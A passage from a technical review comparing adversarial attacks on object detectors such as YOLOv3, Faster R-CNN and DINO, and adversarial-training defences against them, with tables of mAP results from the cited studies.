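Suppose a proposal has logits of 4 for "dog" and −1 for "car", and the attacker wants it labeled "car". The slope of DAG's loss is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "car", however large the gap between them. If the attacker raised the ordinary class loss instead, the slope would start at only 0.007, because the softmax score for "dog" is 0.993. High-confidence proposals would then have almost no influence on the perturbation.

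The RPN's proposals change when the image changes, so relabelling only a few of them would let others take their place. Xie and colleagues therefore loosened the RPN's filter on near-duplicate proposals and attacked the much denser set that remained.

RAP (Robust Adversarial Perturbation), from Li, Tian and colleagues in 2018, attacks the RPN itself. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it lowers the objectness scores and distorts the predicted box shapes. The distortion probably matters because the number of proposals is fixed, so an object's boxes may still rank among the best 300 after their scores fall. Those boxes are of little use if they no longer cover the object.

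UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary), from Wei, Liang and colleagues in 2019, trains a generator, a separate network that turns a clean image into an attacked one in a single pass. The training loss combines DAG's class loss, a term that pushes the features of foreground objects towards random values, and a generative adversarial network (GAN) term that keeps the result looking like a natural image. Nguyen and colleagues cite at most 0.05 seconds per image for the trained generator, compared with a minute or more for DAG and RAP.

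Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, list results for all three attacks on Faster R-CNN and PASCAL VOC, along with TOG's. SSIM measures how similar the attacked image is to the original, with 1 meaning identical:

| Attack | mAP | Time per image | Largest pixel change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | | | 1 |
| UEA | 5.0 | 0.17 s | 87/255 | 0.652 |
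| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 s | 21/255 | 0.994 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 s | 6/255 | 0.999 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 1.68 s | 8/255 | 0.862 |

The detector's mAP is lowest under TOG, but DAG comes within a point of that and changes the image far less. An attacker who has a few seconds and wants to avoid notice might well prefer DAG. UEA is the fastest attack, but its changes to the image are the most visible.

RAP's result seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ran RAP with its published settings in *NumbOD*, on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. It lowered mAP on PASCAL VOC from 74.5 to 47.5. The remaining mAP is about ten times the 4.78 in the table.

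### Why these attacks don't run on YOLOv3

RAP needs an RPN to attack. DAG needs proposals and a second stage that classifies them, and UEA needs both to train its generator. To use these attacks against a one-stage detector, the attacker has to make the perturbation on Faster R-CNN and rely on it transferring. In Yahn and colleagues' table, SSD scores 76.1 mAP on clean images, 64.0 under DAG and 20.0 under UEA. UEA may transfer better because it damages features as well as labels, but its much larger pixel changes could also explain the difference.

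The obstacle comes from how the attacks are formulated, not from any protection in YOLOv3. YOLOv3's candidate boxes also have class scores, and TOG's mislabelling attack alters them in roughly the way DAG alters the class scores of proposals. YOLOv3 also has an objectness score, which is as open to attack as the RPN's.

Choi and Tian ran both FGSM and PGD on YOLOv4, so Zhou and colleagues overstate the case when they write that these attacks can't be applied directly to single-stage models either. An attacker can compute gradients from any detector's training loss.

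### One attack on every design

TOG works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors because it uses whatever loss the detector was trained on. For Faster R-CNN, this includes the RPN and second-stage losses. In a July 2020 study, Chow and colleagues tested TOG on PASCAL VOC with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack reduced mAP to 0.56% for YOLOv3, 0.86% for SSD300 and 2.64% for Faster R-CNN.

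Scores this close to zero can't rank the three detectors, so they don't show that Faster R-CNN is the most robust. If one detector loses half its mAP at a budget of 1/255 and another only at 4/255, both may have lost nearly all of it by 8/255, and a test at that budget wouldn't show the fourfold difference between them. The few points that remain could depend on the number of attack steps or on a handful of easy images. A useful ranking would need results at several smaller budgets.

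NumbOD, the attack that Zhou and colleagues designed, shows how unstable such rankings are. It uses only a detector's final boxes and class scores, so it needs no RPN, anchors or NMS. For each object it selects the boxes that fit best, pulls their corners towards the top left corner of the image, and raises "background" over the true class. It also concentrates the perturbation in fine texture. Zhou and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 on nine detectors, including these seven:

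| Detector | Type | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VOC, clean | VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 50.98 | 0.38 | 74.45 | 0.54 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Two-stage | 51.28 | 0.27 | 75.09 | 0.22 |
| Sparse R-CNN | Two-stage | 47.58 | 3.62 | 70.60 | 3.21 |
| YOLOv5 | One-stage | 53.32 | 0.59 | 69.42 | 2.14 |
| VFNet | One-stage | 51.31 | 5.49 | 73.95 | 1.96 |
| TOOD | One-stage | 51.80 | 2.69 | 57.41 | 2.54 |
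| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 60.79 | 1.69 | 78.51 | 3.22 |

VFNet retains the most accuracy under attack on COCO but ranks fifth of the seven detectors on PASCAL VOC, where Deformable DETR retains the most. Faster R-CNN, the most robust of three detectors under the TOG attack, ranks near the bottom in this comparison. The differences between detectors are too small to support Zhou and colleagues' claim that Cascade R-CNN and RepPoints are especially vulnerable. All nine detectors fail when the attacker has their weights.

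### Which detectors lose more to transferred attacks

Transferred attacks are weaker, so their results spread out more. Chow and colleagues also tested the TOG images on detectors other than the one they came from:

| Images made on | Tested on | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 0.56 |
| YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 55.57 |
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 2.64 |
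| Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | 83.43 | 79.47 |

Faster R-CNN loses 18% of its mAP on adversarial images generated against YOLOv3, while YOLOv3 loses only 5% on those generated against Faster R-CNN. Either YOLOv3 is a better source of perturbations or Faster R-CNN is easier to fool, and two detectors aren't enough to tell which.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a larger experiment that helps here. They used EBAD, which combines several known models, called surrogates, to attack an unknown one. It lowers a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses towards a wrong label:

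Σₘ αₘ · L(θₘ, x + δ, y′), where the weights αₘ add up to 1

After each query to the victim, EBAD adjusts the weights in favour of the surrogates that help most. In this experiment there was only one surrogate at a time. Nguyen and colleagues tried all 49 pairings of seven detectors on 500 COCO images, with a budget of 10/255. In a separate test on 5,000 images, they added random noise with the same limit. These are the percentages of mAP that each victim lost:

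| Victim | EBAD made on the victim itself | EBAD made on the six others, average | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 | 22.8 | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| GLIP, Swin-T | 14.9 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNetV2 | 43.4 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

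FCOS is a one-stage detector without anchors, and GLIP is a detector trained on images together with text.

Attack strength varies little with the source model. Averaged over the six other victims, images made on Faster R-CNN lowered detection performance by 8.0%, and those made on DETR, the weakest source, lowered it by 6.4%. It varies much more with the victim, from 4.4 to 11.1%. This suggests that the lopsided result of Chow and colleagues comes mostly from Faster R-CNN being an easier victim.

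Random noise also does more than half as much damage as the transferred attack in every row, and the order of the victim detectors by damage is almost the same for both. Much of the apparent resistance to transferred attacks may therefore be ordinary tolerance of noise. Such tolerance offers less protection against a determined attacker, who can look for a perturbation that transfers better.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a detector's robustness to white-box attacks is unrelated to its robustness to black-box attacks. YOLOv3 with MobileNetV2 is the clearest case, because its performance drops the most under perturbations crafted against it and the least under those crafted against other detectors.

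### Two copies of YOLOv3

TOG's weak transfer from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN could come from the difference in design, but its images also transferred poorly between the two YOLOv3 implementations that Winter and colleagues tested. This was true of every version of the attack. The original copy, from Chow and colleagues, is the source of the images, and the other comes from MMDetection, a popular collection of detectors:

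| TOG attack | Original copy | MMDetection copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 | 59.47 |
| Vanishing | 17.22 | 66.87 |
| Fabrication | 37.09 | 68.15 |
| Mislabelling, second-highest class | 20.53 | 70.24 |
| Mislabelling, lowest class | 16.44 | 69.68 |

The MMDetection copy loses 22% of its mAP to the untargeted attack, only slightly more than the 18% Faster R-CNN lost in the earlier test. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but switching to a different copy of YOLOv3 seems to protect against TOG almost as well as switching to a different kind of detector. A transfer test between two designs needs a second copy of the source model as a control, which most papers don't include.

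Even on the original copy, the vanishing attack left an mAP of 17.22, while Chow and colleagues had reported 0.31 on the same dataset. Winter and colleagues don't explain the gap. Small differences in how the software stores or resizes the images might be enough to cause it.

Resizing alone can undo most of an attack's effect. Winter and colleagues tested this with AFOG, Yahn and colleagues' attack, which changes the image after the detector's software has resized it. With perturbations limited to 30 out of 255, AFOG left DETR with an mAP of 13.23 at the resized dimensions. When Winter and colleagues scaled the attacked images back to their original dimensions, mAP rose to 66.56.

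Resizing can weaken an attack because it blends neighbouring pixels. If an attack raises one pixel by 8 and lowers the next by 8, their average doesn't change. Attackers can allow for this by including the resizing step in the optimisation, as patch attacks do with distance and angle. But a near-zero score for an attack on the resized image is little evidence of what an attacker could achieve if they had to supply an ordinary photograph.

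### OSFD and the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Winter and colleagues compares attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on PASCAL VOC. They left out TOG because it transfers poorly, and they left out vanishing attacks because they found no recent one with public code. Their results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that only lower objectness.

The strongest attack in the benchmark is OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion), from Ding and colleagues in 2024. It suppresses the internal features that matter most for an object and amplifies those around them, so that the detector confuses objects with their surroundings. It also varies the image during optimisation so that the perturbation depends less on the source model.

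These are the percentages of mAP lost to OSFD, made on three different detectors, and to the mislabelling attacks CAA and EBAD at their strength setting of 30:

| Detector | Backbone | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | CAA | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 91.3 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 92.1 | 74.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
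| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 41.2 | 39.0 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 54.7 | 53.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |

CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so only the other five rows measure transfer for these two attacks. The EBAD column shows results for the version that queried YOLOv3.

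OSFD attacks crafted on YOLOv3 degraded Faster R-CNN almost as much as YOLOv3 itself, while TOG attacks barely transferred between the two detectors. The choice of attack matters more here than whether the detector has one stage or two. OSFD took 44 seconds per image, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA, so none of the three is fast enough to attack video in real time.

The benchmark also separates localisation from classification. Its localisation score is average precision with all the classes merged into one, so a wrong label costs nothing. The classification score is

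CSR = objects found with the right label / all real objects

A missed object lowers CSR as much as a mislabelled one, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures. If a detector finds three of four cars and labels one of those three a truck, CSR is 0.5, and half of the shortfall comes from the missed car.

The two scores still help to tell attacks apart. EBAD cuts YOLOv3's localisation score by 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%, as expected from an attack on labels. OSFD made on YOLOv3 reduces localisation more than CSR, with cuts of 93.5% and 70.2%. YOLOv3 still finds a quarter of all objects with the right label, but its localisation score falls to about 5, probably because false boxes outrank the correct ones.

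This part of the benchmark mistakenly gives the same numbers for FCOS and Mask R-CNN, which have different backbones and very different mAP results. The numbers probably belong to FCOS. They include a clean localisation score of 81.6, and every other detector's localisation score is slightly above its mAP. That pattern fits FCOS, which has a clean mAP of 78.9, but not Mask R-CNN, which has 86.9. Mask R-CNN's own figures seem to be missing.

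### Do transformers resist attacks?

DINO is the only detector in the benchmark that keeps most of its accuracy under every attack. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks do not transfer to modern transformer detectors such as DINO.

The other rows make it doubtful that transformers are the reason. DETR detects objects with a transformer but has a convolutional backbone, and it loses 89.5% to OSFD attacks crafted on YOLOv3. Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, which combines a transformer backbone with region proposals, loses 85.5%. YOLOX, a convolutional one-stage detector from 2021, withstands CAA and EBAD much better than DETR.

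DINO was also never a source model, so it was tested only on perturbations made for other detectors. Those made for Mask R-CNN, which has a smaller backbone from the same Swin family, reduced its mAP the most, by 40.2%. A source model with the same backbone as DINO might reduce it further.

AFOG shows what happens when the attacker has the transformer's weights. It builds the image as

x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

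where P is the perturbation, A is a map of weights with one entry per pixel value, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. P starts as random noise and A starts at 1 everywhere. Each of ten steps updates both to make the box and class predictions worse. The map learns where the perturbation does most harm, which may include background such as the sky above a boat, and the projection Π keeps the total change within 8/255. Learning the map improved the attack by 15.1% on average compared with the same attack without it.

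Yahn and colleagues attacked 12 detectors with transformer heads. These are some of the COCO scores, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | AFOG, fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
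| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

DINO with Swin-L, which stood out in the benchmark, resists transferred attacks but falls from 56.8 to 7.3 when the attacker has its weights.

DETR shows even more clearly that a model can look robust because the attack is weak against it. It looked like the most robust model in the white-box tests of Nguyen and colleagues, where EBAD reduced its mAP by only 8%, but AFOG reduces it by 90%. AlignDETR and DETA also look fairly robust until the attacker switches to the vanishing version.

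ConvNeXt and ViTDet are useful to compare because both models use DINO's head, but ConvNeXt is convolutional and ViTDet is a transformer. Their scores are nearly identical before and after AFOG. However, the attack reduces both scores to almost nothing, so the test can't rule out a difference at smaller attack budgets.

AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. In their results table, Yahn and colleagues report that it lowers mAP to 2.28 on YOLOv3, 0.50 on SSD300 and 2.38 on Faster R-CNN, but their text gives 2.62 for YOLOv3 and 2.07 for Faster R-CNN. With either set of figures, TOG is stronger than AFOG on YOLOv3 and slightly weaker on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN.

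AFOG's claimed 82.7% improvement over the next best attack on Swin is less meaningful because it mainly reflects a difference in access. AFOG had the victim's weights, while the other attack was made on a different model.

### One stage or two

Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack, and attribute it partly to their smaller receptive fields. Their own white-box results for YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN don't show a consistent advantage. These are the COCO scores after ten steps:

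| Attack | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 58.1 |
| TOG, untargeted | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| TOG, vanishing | 32.1 | 40.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 38.3 | 45.0 |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 41.2 | 45.1 |
| DPAttack (patch) | 45.0 | 46.5 |
| DPatch (patch) | 50.7 | 54.4 |

All three TOG attacks reduce YOLOv3's mAP by a larger percentage than Faster R-CNN's, EBAD reduces both by 22%, and the two patch attacks reduce Faster R-CNN's by a larger percentage. The patch results are uncertain because the paper reports a 22.7% drop for DPAttack on YOLOv3, while a fall from 52.8 to 45.0 is only 15%. But Zhu and colleagues found that hiding a person from Faster R-CNN took a larger patch than hiding one from YOLOv3, so which detector is more vulnerable may depend on the kind of patch.

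YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN also have different backbones, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the second stage. RetinaNet is a fairer comparison for Faster R-CNN because it has one stage but also uses anchors and the same ResNet-50 backbone. In the experiment with 49 pairings, the two lost almost the same share of mAP to transferred attacks (11.1 and 10.0%) and to random noise. When attacked with perturbations computed on their own weights, RetinaNet lost 27.4% and Faster R-CNN lost 17.4%. If the second stage helps at all, it seems to help mostly against an attacker who has the weights, and the only evidence for that comes from EBAD.

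*DetectSec* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 attacks on 18 detectors. According to Nguyen and colleagues, six of the detectors were one-stage and 12 were two-stage, and only two of the attacks were specific to object detection. Du and colleagues report that many conclusions from image classification don't carry over to object detection. For example, they found that targeted attacks were stronger than untargeted ones on two-stage detectors.

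That finding may not hold for attacks designed for detectors. In the table above, untargeted TOG damages Faster R-CNN more than the vanishing and fabrication versions do, both of which target a particular result.

### Backbone and training

The backbone has a clearer effect than the number of stages, at least on transfer. When OSFD is used to make adversarial images on Faster R-CNN, all three detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone (one two-stage, one single-stage and one transformer) lose 93 to 97% of their mAP. The four detectors with other backbones lose 15 to 78%.

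EBAD shows a weaker pattern. Adversarial images made on Faster R-CNN reduced RetinaNet's performance by 19.1%, but FCOS's by only 6.6% and DETR's by 7.4%, although all four detectors share a backbone. RetinaNet also uses anchors, as Faster R-CNN does, while FCOS and DETR do not. The reason may be that attacks on features transfer between detectors with similar backbones, while attacks on labels also need similar heads.

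A detector's backbone also affects its robustness, though strong attacks hide this effect, as they do the effect of the detector's design. EBAD reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 43.4% with a MobileNetV2 backbone and by 22.8% with Darknet-53. Chow and colleagues saw no such gap between Darknet-53 and the older MobileNetV1 under TOG's vanishing attack, which reduced mAP to below 1 with both. Zhou and colleagues likewise found scores below 1 for Faster R-CNN with three backbones.

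Training is the hardest factor to isolate, since newer detectors usually have better training recipes, more data and newer architectures all at once. Nguyen and colleagues made EBAD images with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates and tested them on 26 detectors:

| Detector | mAP lost |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15.1% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 16.6% |
| RTMDet, four sizes | 7.4–9.8% |
| GLIP, five versions | 4.3–9.1% |
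| Grounding DINO, two sizes | 4.1–5.8% |

RTMDet is a convolutional one-stage detector, yet it does much better than DETR and nearly as well as most versions of GLIP. A detector's age predicts these results better than whether it is a transformer. Newer detectors could be doing better because they are trained better, but none of these tests compares the same architecture trained in two ways.

Adding SSD and FCOS to the surrogates raised the losses on nearly every detector, for example from 8.5% to 12.3% on the smallest RTMDet. A more varied set of surrogates probably makes the perturbation depend less on the quirks of any one model.

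Most models lost more on small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) than on large ones. The second-largest RTMDet, for example, lost 17.1% on small objects and 5.4% on large ones. YOLOv3 with Darknet-53 lost 20.8% on small objects and 22.4% on large ones, although Nguyen and colleagues count YOLOv3 among the detectors with a wide gap between the two.

Deliberately varying a detector's training gives the best evidence of what that training does. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) describes the backbone as a part that isn't specific to detection, so it can be pretrained on other images. Winter and colleagues credit this line of work with showing that pretraining the backbone on adversarial examples makes a detector much more robust without changing the detector's architecture.

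## Adversarial training of one-stage detectors

Adversarial training puts perturbed images into a model's training set so that the model learns to resist them. It changes only the weights, so the finished detector runs as fast as before. Training usually takes longer, and accuracy on clean images usually falls.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has perturbed every image:

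minimise over θ the average over images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, usually FGSM or PGD, and the outer minimisation is normal training on the attacked images. Each update changes the weights, so the training program has to compute new perturbations for every batch. With ten-step PGD, an update takes eleven backward passes instead of one. FreeAT reduces this computation by using one backward pass to get the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It updates both at once, repeats this several times on the same batch, and cuts the number of passes through the dataset in proportion.

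A linear model shows one reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the earlier example, where a budget of 8/255 could lower the logit by 16, the absolute weights add up to 519. For an object with a logit of 4 to remain detected under the same budget, the sum has to stay below about 128. Adversarial training lowers the sum by making the model ignore many weak clues spread over large numbers of pixels, although those clues help on clean images. Lipschitz-constrained networks, which limit how fast any output can change as the input changes, have a similar restriction built in.

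### When the losses disagree

A detector's loss has several terms, and a change to the image that raises one may lower another. Zhang and Wang compared the gradients of the classification and localisation losses pixel by pixel in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019), and found that they differed in size and often in direction. But the two tasks share a backbone, so a one-step attack on the classification loss also made the boxes fit worse, and an attack on the localisation loss also caused wrong labels.

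Suppose an image has only four pixel values, with these gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss | +3 | +1 | −2 | +1 |
| Localisation loss | −1 | −2 | −1 | +2 |

For small changes, an FGSM step raises the losses by these multiples of ε:

| Loss under attack | Classification | Localisation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 7 | 0 | 7 |
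| Localisation | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Both together | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Zhang and Wang's concern was that an attack on both losses is a compromise that hits neither task as hard as it could. Their training method keeps the tasks apart:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. From there, take one step that raises the classification loss and, separately, one step that raises the localisation loss.
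3. Keep whichever of the two images has the higher overall loss.
4. Update the weights on that image.

This is an odd way to solve the inner maximisation. For small changes to the image, attacking the combined loss always raises it at least as much as attacking either task's loss alone. Choosing between the single-task attacks therefore produces weaker training images by that measure, so any benefit must come from something other than stronger attacks.

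There did seem to be a benefit. Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch on PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255 and attacked each model using its own weights. These are the mAP scores:

| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Classification attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Localisation attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
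| Attacks on both losses | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| The stronger single-task attack | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The method lowered clean mAP by 24 points, a third of the original score. RAP lowers the defended model's mAP by only about 3 points, while the classification attack lowers it by 19, so testing a defence with RAP alone overstates its robustness.

Zhang and Wang's method raised YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 0.1 to 27.6 under DAG and from 8.1 to 44.3 under RAP. Both attacks were designed for region-based detectors, so Zhang and Wang must have adapted them. On COCO, the defended YOLOv3 scored 24.0 on clean images and 21.5 under RAP. They report no clean score for an undefended YOLOv3 trained the same way, but the defence lowered SSD's clean score from 39.8 to 27.8, so it probably lowered YOLOv3's by a large amount too.

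The defended SSD scored slightly higher on images with perturbations transferred from other detectors (49.2 to 49.5) than on clean images (48.0). It had trained only on perturbed images, so mildly perturbed images may be closer to its training data than clean ones.

Later experiments didn't reproduce the advantage of Zhang and Wang's method over attacking both losses together. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* repeated the comparison on SSD and found 19.6 AP under a classification attack for their method, against 20.7 for plain training on the combined loss. Clean accuracy was also nearly equal, at 55.3 and 54.8. The combined-loss model in the original comparison did unusually badly on clean images, so it may have trained poorly. The gradients of the two losses do conflict, but choosing between single-task attacks doesn't seem to help much.

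### Training on objectness attacks

Choi and Tian extended the method to YOLOv4 by adding the objectness loss. Their algorithm makes three one-step perturbations of each image, one per loss term, and keeps the one with the highest total loss. It then trains on that image together with the clean one. They also trained models on each kind of attack alone. All the training used a budget of 4/255, and so did the test, a ten-step PGD attack on objectness:

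| Training images | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 28.43 | 22.17 |
| Localisation attacks | 37.86 | 33.23 |
| Classification attacks | 39.29 | 31.71 |
| Objectness attacks | 49.43 | 33.30 |
| Attacks on the combined loss | 39.65 | 34.58 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 36.13 | 33.26 |
| The strongest of three attacks | 42.26 | 34.77 |

On KITTI, training on objectness attacks gained 21 points, and the older method gained less than 8. On COCO_traffic, every kind of adversarial training gained between 9.5 and 12.6 points. The strongest-of-three method gained the most, but its 0.19-point lead over ordinary combined-loss training is too small to rank the two.

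Choi and Tian suggest that the classification and localisation gradients conflict more on KITTI, so ignoring both and focusing on objectness produces a better model. The amount of data is another possible explanation. They trained on half of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, compared with 71,536 images for COCO_traffic, and the choice of attack may matter more when there are few training examples.

It is also surprising that the strongest-of-three method did 7 points worse on KITTI than training on objectness attacks alone. If the objectness attack had usually raised the total loss most, the two methods would have trained on nearly the same images, so the algorithm must often have picked another attack. This suggests that total loss is a poor guide to which attack does the most damage.

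Choi and Tian report clean scores only for the undefended model, so how much clean accuracy the defended models lose is unknown. The attacker in these tests had full access to the weights. A test attack on all three losses gave results within 1.2 points of those in the table, but neither test used an attack designed specifically to hide objects, so the defended models could still be vulnerable to an attack like TOG's vanishing form.

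### Starting from a robust backbone

Most detectors start from a backbone pretrained to classify the million or more photographs in ImageNet. The earlier defences used backbones trained on clean ImageNet images and introduced perturbed images only when training the detector. *On the Importance of Backbone* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2025) argues that this is too late, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and detection datasets are small. It proposes training the backbone on perturbed ImageNet images first, then training the whole detector adversarially, with the backbone's learning rate set to a tenth of its usual value.

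The study first tested older defences with a stronger attack, PGD with twenty steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. Earlier papers had used steps as large as the whole budget, which jump from one edge of the allowed range to the other. AARD, a defended SSD, had a reported AP of 41.5 but scored 0.7 under the stronger attack, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. AARD relies on a component that recognises adversarial images, but the component detected only large perturbations, so several small steps evaded it.

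An experiment on Faster R-CNN separates the effect of the backbone from the rest of the recipe. All four models in this table had the same kind of adversarial training on PASCAL VOC, with a budget of 8/255:

| Starting backbone | Backbone's learning rate | Clean | Classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary detector | Normal | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | Normal | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | Zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
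| Robust | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The detector with the frozen backbone resisted attacks almost as well as the best model, even though the backbone was never trained on attacked detection images. Training at the normal learning rate erased nearly all the benefit of the robust backbone.

For one-stage detectors, the best evidence comes from FCOS on COCO with a budget of 4/255. These scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5:

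| FCOS model | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training, ordinary ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 33.9 |
| Adversarial training, robust ResNet-50 | 46.6 | 25.2 | 44.4 |
| Adversarial training, robust ConvNeXt-T | 53.8 | 31.7 | 50.8 |

The robust ResNet-50 raised accuracy under attack and reduced the drop in clean score caused by adversarial training from 25 points to 14. ConvNeXt-T, a more recent backbone of similar size, reduced it further. Some of that improvement would probably have appeared without adversarial training, because ConvNeXt-T is also a better backbone for clean images.

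Changing the rest of the detector mattered less than changing the backbone. With the robust ResNet-50, Faster R-CNN scored 25.5 under the classification attack and the transformer detector DN-DETR scored 27.7, so all three designs were within 2.5 points of each other. Switching the backbone to ConvNeXt-T added 4.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the detector. The study then moved computation from FCOS's head to its backbone, making the backbone deeper and the head narrower. This raised the clean and attacked scores by more than a point each and made the detector slightly faster.

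The attacks used the defended models' own gradients, so the attacker could adapt to the defense. Even the better models found few small objects under attack. FCOS with the robust ResNet-50 scored only 6.4 on them, averaged over the stricter COCO thresholds. FreeAT did about as well as full PGD training in a twentieth of the time. That comparison leaves out training the backbone on ImageNet, which takes a lot of compute and for which the study used a published model.

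Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did not test the YOLO series in *PBCAT* because YOLO models use custom backbones. No robust backbone was available for them, and training one from scratch was beyond the scope of the work. The most successful recipe for one-stage detectors has therefore not been tested on the family that most people use, although nothing about Darknet-53 seems to rule it out.

### Training YOLOv3 on stored attack images

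Winter and colleagues fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 model for 50 epochs on adversarially perturbed PASCAL VOC training images. They computed each perturbation once, before fine-tuning, so their method omits the repeated inner maximisation, which recomputes perturbations as the weights change.

These are mAP scores on the VOC test images. CAA has a strength setting of 30, and EBAD has a setting of 50, which distorts the images visibly:

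| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

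The mixture is the best all-round choice. Including EBAD matters because a model trained on OSFD alone is 11 points worse under EBAD. However, training on EBAD alone is slightly better than the mixture against EBAD, and training on Phantom Sponges is clearly better against Phantom Sponges. The Phantom Sponges result isn't very impressive, since the model only has to learn to ignore a single universal pattern.

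The mixture lowered the score on clean images by only 2.8 points, far less than the methods that recompute their attacks did. When only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations and the rest were clean, the clean score recovered by about 2 points, but the score under OSFD dropped from 53.0 to 23.0.

These numbers look much better than anything in the min-max experiments, probably because the attacker didn't adapt. Winter and colleagues tested the defended models against the same attacks as in the first half of their benchmark and don't mention recomputing them on the new weights. Some of the scores also suggest that the attacks weren't adapted. The model trained on OSFD, for example, scores 73.9 under a weaker version of CAA and 73.5 on clean images, and an attack that raises a detector's score can't be close to the worst case for that detector. The results show that YOLOv3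 can learn to cope with known attacks made for the old model, which is useful against an attacker who can't get the new weights.

### Training against patches

Faint perturbations of the whole image are an imperfect preparation for patches, so PBCAT trains on both at once:

1. For about half of the objects in an image, it picks a square at a random position near the centre of the object's box. A patch in a fixed position would give away where the box is.
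2. It divides the square into 64 parts and keeps the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
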